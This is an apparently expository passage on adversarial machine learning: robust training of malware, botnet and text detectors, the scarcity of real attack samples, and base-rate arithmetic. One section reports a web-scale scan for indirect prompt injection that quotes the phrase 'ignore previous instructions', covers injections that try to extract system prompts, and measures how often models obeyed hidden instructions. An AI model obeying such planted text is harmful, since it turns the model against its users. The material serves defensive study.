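
Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this shortcut on three tasks. For each task, they trained one model on cheap, unrealistic stand-ins and another on the same number of realistic examples. They then compared the models' robust accuracy under a realistic attack:

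| Task | Undefended | Trained on stand-ins | Trained on realistic examples | Seconds per stand-in | Seconds per realistic example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% | 0.002 | 45.3 |

The stand-ins worked perfectly for botnets, helped somewhat with text and did almost nothing for malware.

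#### Botnet traffic

The botnet detectors were neural networks trained on recorded traffic from three botnets. PGD generated the stand-ins, and FENCE generated the realistic examples. FENCE changes one feature and then recalculates the related ones so that all the rules still hold. Adversarial training with PGD raised robust accuracy under FENCE from 0% to 100% for the Neris botnet, from 84.9% to 100% for Rbot and from 70.8% to 100% for Virut. Training on FENCE itself also gave 100% for all three, but it took longer and lowered performance on unaltered traffic slightly more.

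Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that altered real botnet traffic, so they used FENCE, which also alters features rather than traffic. Its examples obey the rules, and it is designed to ensure that matching traffic could exist, but nobody sent that traffic over a network. The experiment therefore shows that PGD training can protect against feature changes that obey the rules, but it doesn't quite show that the training stops attacks made with real traffic.

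#### Text

For text, the stand-ins for realistic examples contained misspellings. The DeepWordBug attack turned "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic examples came from TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms and might produce "faintly executed comedy". A spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.3% of the successful synonym attacks. Still, changing "poorly" to "faintly" alters the meaning, and "realistic" is a looser standard for sentences than for programs, which have to run.

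Dyrmishi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on misspelled examples and, separately, on synonym examples. They tested both versions with TextFooler and with PWWS, another synonym attack that neither had trained on. Under PWWS, training on misspellings produced about half the gain of training on synonyms on Rotten Tomatoes (7.4 points against 15.3), about a third on a set of offensive tweets and a little over half on news articles. Under TextFooler itself, it produced less than a third of the gain on every dataset. Fine-tuning for 20 epochs instead of five, which meant roughly four times as many misspelled examples, never closed the gap.

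#### Windows malware

The malware detector was a random forest, like the chip-monitoring detector in the previous section. A random forest has no gradient for PGD to follow, so Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a separate neural network on the same files and ran PGD on that. They made the realistic examples with AIMED, which repeatedly alters a malware file, runs the new version in an isolated test environment to check that it works, and keeps the versions that best evade the detector.

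Each forest was retrained on attacks based on 1,500 malware files. The PGD examples raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and the working files raised it by 19.0. Increasing the number of PGD examples to 6,000 made no difference. Clean accuracy was no lower with the working files (91.2%) than with the PGD examples (90.6%).

A third set of examples came from MoEvA2, an attack that enforces known relationships between features, such as the rule that a file can't import more individual functions than its stated total. All of its examples satisfied these rules, compared with none of PGD's. Yet retraining on them gave a robust accuracy of 75.8%, slightly below that of the undefended forest. At 36 seconds each, they also took nearly as long to make as the working files. Satisfying the written rules doesn't ensure that a real file with those features exists, or that the changes resemble what a real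 attack does.

#### Why the three tasks differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by the direction and size of the changes. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way in feature space and 0 when they are at right angles. To compare sizes across tasks, they divided the distance an example moved by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class.

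In the botnet data, the changes made by PGD and FENCE had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97. For Neris, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. In the malware data, the similarity between the PGD and AIMED changes was only 0.39. PGD moved its examples 0.02 times the distance to the nearest harmless file, while AIMED moved its examples 42 times that distance.

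Given that last figure, a budget large enough to cover AIMED's changes would also cover many ordinary harmless files, so a detector that called everything within the budget malware would be useless. The defender needs protection against a few very large changes that leave the malware working, and a budget based on distance can't distinguish them from other large changes.

Direction and size don't explain everything. On the film reviews, the misspellings and synonyms had a similarity of 0.89 and nearly equal sizes, so they matched at least as well as the two botnet attacks on both measures. Yet training on the misspellings gave only partial protection against the synonym attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that the misspelled reviews were bunched together while the synonym attacks were more spread out, so the stand-ins left much of the dangerous region uncovered. This is plausible, but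 the explanation was fitted to three tasks after the results were known. The malware case also differs from the botnet case in the type of model, the use of a second model to make the stand-ins, and the choice of retraining on a fixed set. The experiment can't show how much each difference mattered.

### Training on working malware files

A neural network that reads a file's raw bytes avoids hand-picked features, but it doesn't make valid examples easy to produce. In 2023, Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained such a network on three attacks designed to leave a Windows program's behaviour unchanged:

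- A displacement attack moves blocks of instructions elsewhere in the file, adds jumps to reach them and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- A replacement attack rewrites instructions in place as equivalent ones.
- An appending attack adds bytes at the end of the file, where they never run.

All three use the network's gradient to choose among changes that keep the program working. During training, the search ran against an up-to-date copy of the network, and half of each batch consisted of unaltered files. The test attacks had full access to the network and up to 200 rounds to succeed, many more than the displacement and replacement attacks had in training. The table gives their success rates:

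| Attack | Before training | Best result from training on that attack | Training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Replacement | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Appending | 84% | 30% | 21% |

These figures come from 100 malware files, each attacked five times, so differences of a few points may not mean much, but the overall improvement is too large to be chance. Adversarial training can work in the problem space when the defender can generate the attacks.

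Training on one attack gave some protection against others. After a full epoch of training on displacement attacks alone, replacement attacks succeeded about 15% of the time and appending attacks about 65%. Training on replacement attacks gave much less protection against the other two. On a separate set of tricks, such as renaming parts of the file, the network trained on all three attacks had a robust accuracy of 49%, compared with 23% for the original network.

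A file that still works is not necessarily a useful training example. Lucas and colleagues also trained on files with random displacements, which kept the programs working but were not chosen to mislead the network. Displacement attacks then still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% after training on a comparable set of displacements chosen to evade detection. Training on files with random appended bytes was hardly any better. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same with random noise on handwritten digits.

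Lucas and colleagues also trained on stand-ins for valid attacks, which they made by changing whichever bytes most influenced the network's output, whether or not the file would still run. Training on these broken files reduced the success of displacement, replacement and appending attacks by 26%, 16% and 36% respectively. Training on valid examples of a given attack protected against it far more, and the broken files were also worse for ordinary detection. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files, the original network caught 96% of unaltered malware, the network trained on all three valid attacks caught 91%, and the one trained on broken files caught 86%.

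#### The cost in time

An earlier version of the replacement attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One epoch needed 55,000 batches with four attacked files in each, which at that speed would have taken about 31 years on a single worker. Lucas and colleagues made this practical by limiting the attacks to between one and ten rounds, fixing slow parts of the code and spreading the work over more than 140 workers on 13 servers. A five-round replacement attack then took 132 seconds and a five-round displacement attack 63 seconds. An epoch took between one and ten days.

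The weaker attacks were good enough for most purposes. Training on a single round of displacement took 28 seconds per file and cut the attack's success from 90% to 30%. Ten rounds took 101 seconds per file and cut it to 9%. Training on files enlarged by 1% also gave considerable protection against attacks that enlarged them by 5%. Lucas and colleagues concluded that training on an attack that works in a similar way matters more than training on the strongest version.

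Writing the attack takes work in addition to the computation. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that PGD is included in standard software, while an attack on real objects takes specialist knowledge and much trial and error. Mistakes are also easy to make. When Lucas and colleagues ran existing attack code on a much larger collection of files, they found a bug that may have made the code break some of the programs it was supposed to preserve.

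Researchers can reuse attacks that others have made. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, released about 78,000 altered Windows malware files, most of which evade a widely used research detector. A fixed collection like this suits adversarial retraining, provided its labels are right. When Košťál and Jureček added mislabeled altered files amounting to 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

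### Newer tests on malware detectors

Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware result might apply only to random forests. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) ran a similar comparison on a neural network that converts each Windows file into a picture and classifies the picture. PGD could change the pixels directly, but the changed picture generally didn't correspond to a working program. To make valid attacks, Li and colleagues used MalGuise, which reroutes some of a program's function calls through added code that does nothing else.

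Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. PGD training reduced PGD's success rate from 100% to as little as 3.2%, but it gave no consistent protection against MalGuise and sometimes made the detector easier to evade. Training on MalGuise files reduced MalGuise's success rate from 13% to about 5% but left PGD's at 100%. PGD's success matters little in practice, because the images it produces don't correspond to real programs. The failure of PGD training against MalGuise matters more, because MalGuise produces working files. However, MalGuise succeeded only 13% of the time against the undefended detector, which left little room for any defence to show an improvement.

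Making valid examples was practical when Li and colleagues attacked only the most recent training files. Ordinary training took 0.24 hours for each monthly update, and training with these examples took 0.76 hours. Attacking the older training files as well raised the total to 18.4 hours, nearly all of it spent making examples on 30 parallel workers. The extra examples barely improved robustness and greatly reduced the detection of unaltered malware.

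Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argue that validity matters less than earlier studies implied. Across several kinds of Android detector, they found that valid examples helped preserve clean accuracy but improved robustness only under some conditions, which depended on the type of model and its features. They also dispute earlier claims that adding more attack examples doesn't help, and argue that success depends mainly on whether the training examples alter the same features as the real attack. This fits the botnet result, where PGD and FENCE both relied on one feature, and it explains why training on invalid examples can sometimes work.

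#### Variety among valid examples

Even a supply of entirely valid examples can be too narrow. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, hardened seven Android detectors by adding code fragments from harmless apps to malware. They compared two ways of choosing the fragments. APG, the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues introduced, searches separately for each app and always takes the most promising fragment. REPLICANT learns a general strategy by trial and error, and tries many different combinations along the way. After 15 rounds of training, the average attack success rates over the seven detectors were:

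| Detectors trained on | Attacked by APG | Attacked by REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| APG examples | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT examples | 16.3% | 9.9% |

REPLICANT and APG drew on the same fragments and had full access to the detectors. Training on REPLICANT's examples gave better average protection, even against APG. McFadden and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of REPLICANT's examples, since APG reused a small set of fragments and did not try other evasion routes.

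The type of model also made a large difference. A simple linear detector trained on APG examples missed every APG attack. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a linear model is so inflexible that adjusting to new attacks can undo its adjustments to old ones. But the same detector trained on REPLICANT examples let through only about 10% of attacks, so inflexibility can't be the whole cause. The random forest did best, with REPLICANT succeeding only 1.9% of the time. Random forests can therefore benefit greatly from adversarial training if the examples are good, which supports the view that the stand-ins were the problem in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware test.

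Adversarial training protected the detectors only against the fragments used in training. When McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with half of the fragments and gave the attacker the same half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time. When the attacker could use all of the fragments, it succeeded 91.3% of the time. The new fragments removed nearly all the benefit of the training, even though they were valid code of the same general kind and were transplanted in the same way. A defender who can build valid examples therefore also has to guess which fragments the attacker will use.

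Adversarial training also made the detectors perform worse on ordinary apps. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score, which falls with both missed malware and false alarms, dropped from 80.4 to 74.8 after training with REPLICANT examples and to 77.3 after training with APG examples. Later updates could also weaken the protection. When McFadden and colleagues retrained the hardened detectors every month on new, unaltered apps, a fixed attacker's average success over three years was 19.4%, compared with 0.1% when they left the detectors alone. Including attack examples in each update kept it to 0.6%.

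### Detectors that additions cannot fool

If attackers can only add material, a defender may be able to design the detector so that additions never help them evade it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues for handling adversarial examples in the feature mapping, because general-purpose models can't exploit the special properties of programs. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) apply a similar idea to Android malware in *More Is Never Less*.

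Many detectors in effect add up the evidence from a file's features. Suppose one suspicious feature contributes +5 and each ordinary feature contributes −1. Adding ten ordinary features brings the total to −5, and the malware passes as harmless. If the detector instead takes the largest value, the result stays at 5 however many ordinary features the attacker adds. Herzog and colleagues' detector computes many such maxima and combines them so that an increase in one never lowers the malware score. Adding features therefore can't lower the score, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

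None of the five types of attack that Herzog and colleagues tried evaded this detector. Earlier designs with the same guarantee detected noticeably less malware, because ordinary features could no longer count as evidence that a file was harmless. Herzog and colleagues report that their detector largely avoids this loss, because the network can still use ordinary features to compute the values that go into each maximum.

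For this guarantee, the defender needs only a correct description of what attackers can do, not attack examples. Herzog and colleagues assume that the attack keeps every feature of the original malware. That assumption fails if an attacker removes code or disguises it so that the feature-extraction software misses it.

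## Why real attack samples are scarce

A defender who cannot compute the attacks that matter has to collect them, and the collection is usually small. Ordinary spam and malware are plentiful, but there are few samples of attacks built to defeat a model, such as a phishing page (a fake login page that steals passwords) altered until it gets past a detector.

Four things keep such samples scarce:

- Few of these attacks take place.
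- Victims fail to notice many of the ones that succeed.
- Victims who do notice rarely pass the samples on.
- The samples that defenders catch differ from the ones they miss.

The reason for the shortage matters in each case, because it is good news for the defender if few attacks occur, but not if attacks are going unnoticed.

Real samples are useful even to a defender who can compute attacks for training, because they help show whether the assumed perturbation budget matches what attackers do. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on a full-access study of deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to a model's input, and that attackers are free to make larger ones.

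### How many attacks take place

#### Hidden instructions on web pages

The best figures are for prompt injection, because anyone can search the public web for it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 known injection phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and checked the matches partly by hand. They also searched for similar phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

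| | Common Crawl | All three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses searched | 1.2 billion | Not known |
| Confirmed injections | 12,075 | 15,387 |
| Pages | 9,676 | 11,722 |
| Hosts (roughly, websites) | 285 | 2,042 |

Only the Common Crawl column can give a rate, because Censys and Shodan returned pages that already matched a phrase, with no count of the pages that didn't. In Common Crawl, about 8 pages in a million (one in 124,000) contained an injection. By host, the rate is 285 out of 24.8 million, or about 11 in a million. Dividing the combined 2,042 hosts by the same 24.8 million would give 82 in a million, which is seven times too high.

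Most of these injections were not attacks in the usual sense. Site operators had placed 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own pages, and many of the prompts were meant to keep out automated readers or expose them. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. Across all three sources, only 13 injections on 10 pages tried to extract secrets or a system's private instructions. Even if all ten pages were in Common Crawl, that would be one page in 120 million.

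The injected instructions were also weak. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injected pages to 13 language models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. The test covered only summarising, so it is weak evidence about agents that can send email or spend money.

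A Google scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, had similar results. It found pranks, notes to AI summarisers, attempts to promote a business and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction, nearly all of them unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

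Both scans give only a lower bound, because they could find only phrasings close to ones already on a list, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. A site can also show its hidden instructions only to AI agents and send Common Crawl's crawler a harmless page.

The rate per page also differs from the base rate an agent faces, because agents don't visit pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections among the 10,000 most popular sites and more among those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Even among popular sites, job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, so an agent that screens job applicants may encounter injections on far more than 8 pages in a million.

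#### Attacks on other models

There is no public archive of everything that malware detectors and fraud filters have processed. The evidence about these systems comes from incident lists and surveys, which don't include the total number of inputs needed to calculate how often attacks occur.

The best-known review, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), takes its title from its conclusion, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. Their conference talk ended with the words "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese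 and colleagues for this rather than a new search.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. The catalogue's website launched with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021) and had 33 by September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). EC-Council, a security training body, now puts the number at 57. This growth is poor evidence that attacks are increasing, because more effort went into collecting cases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes how a project with 16 companies added more than 20 case studies and made it easier to submit new ones.

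Many entries in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describe research or exercises, so it labels each technique as feasible (it works in a laboratory), demonstrated (it worked in an exercise on a realistic system) or realized (a real attacker used it in an incident).

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed an earlier version of the catalogue. They dropped cases that had no other documentation or relied only on human effort, added some well-known research attacks, and ended with eight cases. In most of them, researchers had carried out the attack or reported the weakness to the company. The clearest crime was in China, where thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check and obtained $77 million through false invoices.

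Surveys suggest a trickle of incidents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 said yes. The descriptions they gave were much less clear-cut:

| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of training data | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
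| Another ordinary cyberattack | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Only one of the three evasions reported among the 139 practitioners was fairly clear, and it involved job-seekers spamming a recruitment system. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

#### Why attackers seldom bother

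Attackers usually have easier options than evasion attacks. Raff and colleagues point out that a malware author can buy or download a "packer", which scrambles a file's contents and gets it past many detectors without any machine learning. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis could more easily edit the medical record than alter the scan undetected.

Limited access is another obstacle for attackers. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a 2023 study of how companies use AI, suggests that practitioners worry little about attacks because they give outsiders little access to their models. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's layered spam defences. The early layers block attacks that rely on volume, including repeated test messages, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the end. The system also delays its response, which makes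 it hard for spammers to learn what worked.

But attackers can evade detection without computing gradients. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few test submissions as possible. The winners needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both teams relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker without gradients could also make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. Evtimov and colleagues judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. There is therefore strong evidence that attackers rarely compute gradients against live systems, but much weaker evidence that evasion in general is rare.

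### Successes that nobody notices

A successful evasion attack makes the model give a wrong answer, but models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs and one input in a million is a successful attack. A million inputs would then produce about 10,000 ordinary mistakes and one successful attack. A defender who found every mistake would still have to work out which ones an attacker had caused.

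Practitioners often don't try to collect attack samples. Six of those who told Grosse and colleagues that evasion was relevant to their work explained it as something other than a security problem, such as a badly fitted model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) found that most of the 28 organisations interviewed lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models.

A detector's own records can worsen the shortage of attack samples by leaving out the attacks that fool it most completely. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector, which passed pages to human experts when it was uncertain about them. In July 2022 alone, it passed on about 9,000 pages. These samples are useful, but they include only pages that scored close to the decision boundary. A phishing page that the detector confidently judged harmless would not be among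 them, and Biggio and colleagues pointed out that a sensible attacker aims for that kind of confident mistake.

Victims discover some attacks later through their consequences. A bank eventually notices that money was stolen, and the tax office in China could count its losses. But copying data leaves the original in place, and a person steered towards a product by a hidden instruction may never find out. Nobody has measured what share of successful evasions is discovered, so any figure, including the one in the arithmetic below, is an assumption.

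Failed attacks are a more promising source of samples. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every component of the system. A defender who logs rejected inputs may therefore have several near misses for each success, and a run of similar failures from one account is easier to recognise as an attack than a single error.

### Samples that victims keep to themselves

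There is little evidence on secrecy. One person declined to take part in Grosse and colleagues' survey, citing confidentiality. Of the 24 who reported a circumvention, nine left the description blank or wrote something as brief as "no details". They may have been protecting their employers or may not have known more.

Companies have reasons not to share attacks that evaded their detectors. Publishing a working sample shows other attackers how to get past the detector, may expose customers' data, and reveals that the detector failed. Apruzzese and colleagues made closer cooperation between companies and researchers one of their four main recommendations. Their own access to phishing pages depended on such cooperation, and they do not name the company that supplied the pages.

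Published material about real attacks is often useless for training. ATLAS case studies, for example, describe incidents. PromptRiskDB's copy of one, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, reports that someone found adversarial examples in a commercial detector's logs. It lists four steps and four techniques and gives the attacker as unknown, but includes no pages to train on. The incident closely resembles the one Apruzzese and colleagues studied and may be the same, in which case two entries in the literature rest on a single set of logs.

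Apruzzese and colleagues released screenshots of 100 of the evasive phishing pages. These could help train a detector that analyzes a page's appearance, but not one that uses its code.

### Why the attacks that get caught are unrepresentative

Every method of collecting attacks favours some kinds over others. Most of the 9,000 phishing pages that the detector was uncertain about were unlike anything in its training data, but weren't disguised. Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a small part of the remainder and found tricks that security specialists had known for decades. Attackers may prefer old tricks, or new ones may have fooled the detector so well that it wasn't uncertain, which would have kept them out of the sample.

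The web scans have the same weakness. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found were direct attempts to override the reader's task, and suggest that defenders focus on that pattern. But many of the phrases they searched for were commands to ignore earlier instructions. An injection written as a helpful note about delivery times would not have matched any of their search phrases.

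A collection can be badly distorted if it includes only the attacks that defenders notice. Suppose attackers use a crude trick and a subtle one equally often, and defenders notice half of the crude attacks and 1% of the subtle ones. For every 200 attacks, the collection gains 50 crude samples and one subtle one, so it is 98% crude. If a detector retrained on this collection learned to stop every crude attack and no subtle ones, it would score 98% on new samples from the same source but stop only 50% of the attacks people actually send.

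Giving the one subtle sample more weight in training might help a little, but weighting cannot add a trick that the collection lacks. A larger collection from the same source does not help either. The error in the score stays at 48 points whether the defender has 50 samples or 50,000.

The 15,387 injections use only 363 different wordings, and 54 of those account for 95% of the total. New injections also appear slowly. Khodayari and colleagues looked for year-old copies of the affected pages, and 65.8% of the copies they could retrieve already contained an injection. A defender who repeated the scan every year would mostly collect the same sentences again.

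### The arithmetic of rare attacks

#### Collecting samples

The number of samples a defender can expect is the number of inputs, times the base rate, times the share of attacks that someone notices:

samples = inputs × base rate × share noticed

With one attack per million inputs and 10% of attacks noticed, 1,000 samples take

1,000 / (0.000001 × 0.1) = 10 billion inputs

A company that handles a million inputs a day would need about 27 years to see ten billion, while one that handles a billion a day would need ten days. Scarcity therefore depends partly on an organization's size, and a large email provider can collect samples of attacks that a hospital or a small bank will see at most once.

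#### Sorting real attacks from false alarms

A defender might hope to speed things up by running a detector over the traffic and keeping whatever it flags. Take a good detector, which catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless inputs. A million inputs contain one attack, which it will probably catch, and produce about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

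(0.9 × 0.000001) / (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0009

or 0.09%. For each attack caught, someone has to look through about 1,100 false alarms. At five minutes each, that is more than 90 hours of work per sample, and 1,000 samples would take one person roughly 46 years of full-time work.

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the defender would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

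The phrase search of Common Crawl came close to that standard. It wrongly flagged about 16,000 passages across 1.2 billion addresses, which was slightly more than half of its matches. Many of these passages were probably in articles about prompt injection. False matches were this rare because the phrases are so specific, which also meant the search could find only attacks that use them.

#### What an absence of attacks can prove

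Suppose a defender has experts check 10,000 randomly chosen inputs and they find no attacks. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, under the usual 95% standard:

p ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

A system that receives a million inputs a day could still be receiving 300 attacks a day. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, experts would have to check about three million inputs and find no attacks. All this assumes that they would recognise an attack.

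#### Testing with a few samples

The same formula limits what a defender can learn about a finished model. If the model stops all ten real attacks kept for testing, its true detection rate could be as low as 74%. With five attacks, it could be as low as 55%. Supporting a claim of 99% detection takes about 300 attacks with no misses. At the rates above, finding that many would take three billion inputs.

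Even those figures are too favourable, because they are calculated as if each sample were an independent draw from the attacks the model will face. Three hundred copies of one wording are closer to one test than to 300. Holding out whole attack families, as Rahman and Tajdari did with disguised training runs, requires several families with enough samples in each.

Scarcity therefore hurts testing as well as training. Defenders can generate attacks to enlarge the training set, but without real ones they can't directly test whether the training helped against what attackers actually do.

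### Does rarity mean low risk?

If attacks are this rare, a defender might reasonably do nothing about them. Raff and colleagues use a simple cost comparison to argue that most companies should put off building robust models.

Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c and a successful attack costs C. The ordinary model fails on every attack, while the robust one does as well on attacks as on anything else. Adding up the errors of each model, the two cost the same when

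C / c = (1 − p)z / (p(A − z))

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a model has 95% accuracy and attacks make up 1% of inputs, so the robust version is worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 94.05% (0.99 × 0.95).

The formula gives much more striking results at lower rates. For a model with 95% accuracy that would lose one percentage point:

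| Share of inputs that are attacks | How many times worse than an ordinary error an attack must be |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05 |
| 0.03% | 35 |
| One in a million | 10,600 |

These figures are too favorable to the robust model, because in practice it would still let some attacks through and because they leave out the extra cost of training it. If it stopped only half of the attacks, the required ratios would nearly double.

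Raff and colleagues prefer to make attacks harder by other means. A company can require a credit card or a registered device before anyone can use the model, retrain the model regularly so that previously prepared attacks stop working, or add a check that doesn't depend on machine learning. In the Chinese tax case, they suggest registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

Raff and colleagues accept the objection that some attacks are 10,600 times worse than an ordinary error. If an ordinary error costs $5 of someone's time, the break-even loss at one attack in a million is about $53,000 per attack, which a fraudulent payment could easily exceed. Their example is a loan approved in error, where an honest borrower may return the money but a criminal will have moved it out of reach.

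The software developer Simon Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of prompt injections "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs only one success to steal private data. He is right about persistence, since an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against such a filter has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But the objection applies equally to adversarial training. The malware detector that Lucas and colleagues hardened still missed more than a tenth of the kinds of attack it was trained on. Where one success would be ruinous, the objection is a reason to limit what the system is allowed to do, which is close to what Raff and colleagues recommend.

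A second objection is that attacks won't stay rare. Google expects prompt injection to grow in scale and sophistication, because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to cut their costs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with generative models to using them on an industrial scale. If attacks kept growing by 32% every three months, they would be ten times as common in about two years, and the required ratio would fall from 10,600 to about 1,060. A three-month trend is a weak basis for that forecast, but Raff and colleagues themselves expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way into companies that improve only their other defences, and they advise including robustness in long-term plans.

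The comparison is uncertain because p has to include successful attacks that nobody noticed. If a company notices one attack in ten, the true rate is ten times the one it has recorded. Even so, the conclusion wouldn't change for a company whose attacks do about as much damage as its ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues propose random audits to put an upper limit on p. An audit of 10,000 inputs that finds no attacks puts that limit at 0.03%. At that rate, an attack has to be only 35 times worse than an ordinary error to justify the robust model. At one in a million, it has to be 10,600 times worse. The audit result is consistent with both rates. If an attack on a company would be between 35 and 10,600 times worse than an ordinary error, the company can't decide whether the robust model is justified just from never having seen an attack.

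An average attack rate is also a poor guide to the risk for a particular target, because attackers choose whom to attack. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models for other companies' products. They also single out antivirus software, which anyone can install at home and take apart. Researchers did this with one product and found that strings copied from its list of trusted programs would make it classify malware as harmless. Raff and colleagues say robust machine learning was one of the few defences available in that case.

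## Training on a handful of captured attacks

Simply adding a few captured attacks to the training data has almost no effect, and the usual ways of giving them more influence create new problems.

### How much one attack counts

If one training example in a million is an attack, it carries a millionth of the weight in the average loss. A detector that labels everything harmless is right 99.9999% of the time, so learning to recognise the attack would barely raise its accuracy. With batches of 128, the attack appears in one batch out of about 7,800.

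The attack's influence grows somewhat as training continues. Once the detector is confident about harmless inputs, their losses are close to zero, while the loss on the misclassified attack is still large. If the harmless inputs have an average loss of 0.001 and the attack has a loss of 10, the attack accounts for about 1% of the total.

The two standard ways to increase a rare attack's influence further are oversampling, which repeats it in the training data, and reweighting, which multiplies its loss. Repeating an attack 1,000 times has the same effect on the total loss as multiplying its loss by 1,000. But repetition spreads that effect over many batches, while a very large weight can cause one huge update.

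Neither method adds information. To give five attacks as much total weight as a million harmless inputs, each attack has to count as much as 200,000 harmless inputs. A large network can then bring the loss close to zero by memorising the five attacks, including accidental details such as a name or a typing error. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) cites this overfitting as a known risk of both methods and adds that both can make a network's learned features worse.

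### Correcting the threshold

Giving attacks a larger share of the training data also raises the detector's estimate of the probability that any input is an attack. The defender can correct for this exactly if the attacks and harmless inputs seen in deployment resemble those in training and only their proportions differ.

The log-odds of an attack are the logarithm of the probability that an input is an attack divided by the probability that it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, they are the sum of two terms:

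log-odds = log [ p(x | attack) / p(x | harmless) ] + log [ share of attacks / share of harmless inputs ]

The first term is the evidence in the input x itself, and the second depends only on how common attacks are. If attacks make up a share α of the training data, the second term is log[α/(1 − α)]. In real use, with a base rate π, it should be log[π/(1 − π)]. The defender therefore has to add the difference to the detector's log-odds:

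log[ π(1 − α) / (α(1 − π)) ]

If half the training examples are attacks and the base rate is one in a million, the correction to the log-odds is about −13.8. If the detector gives an input a 99.9% probability of being an attack, the log-odds are 6.9 before the correction and −6.9 after it, which is a probability of about 0.1%.

The defender may still be right to block the input. If missing an attack is 10,000 times worse than blocking a harmless input, it makes sense to block anything whose corrected probability of being an attack is above about one in 10,000, which corresponds to 99% on the detector's original scale.

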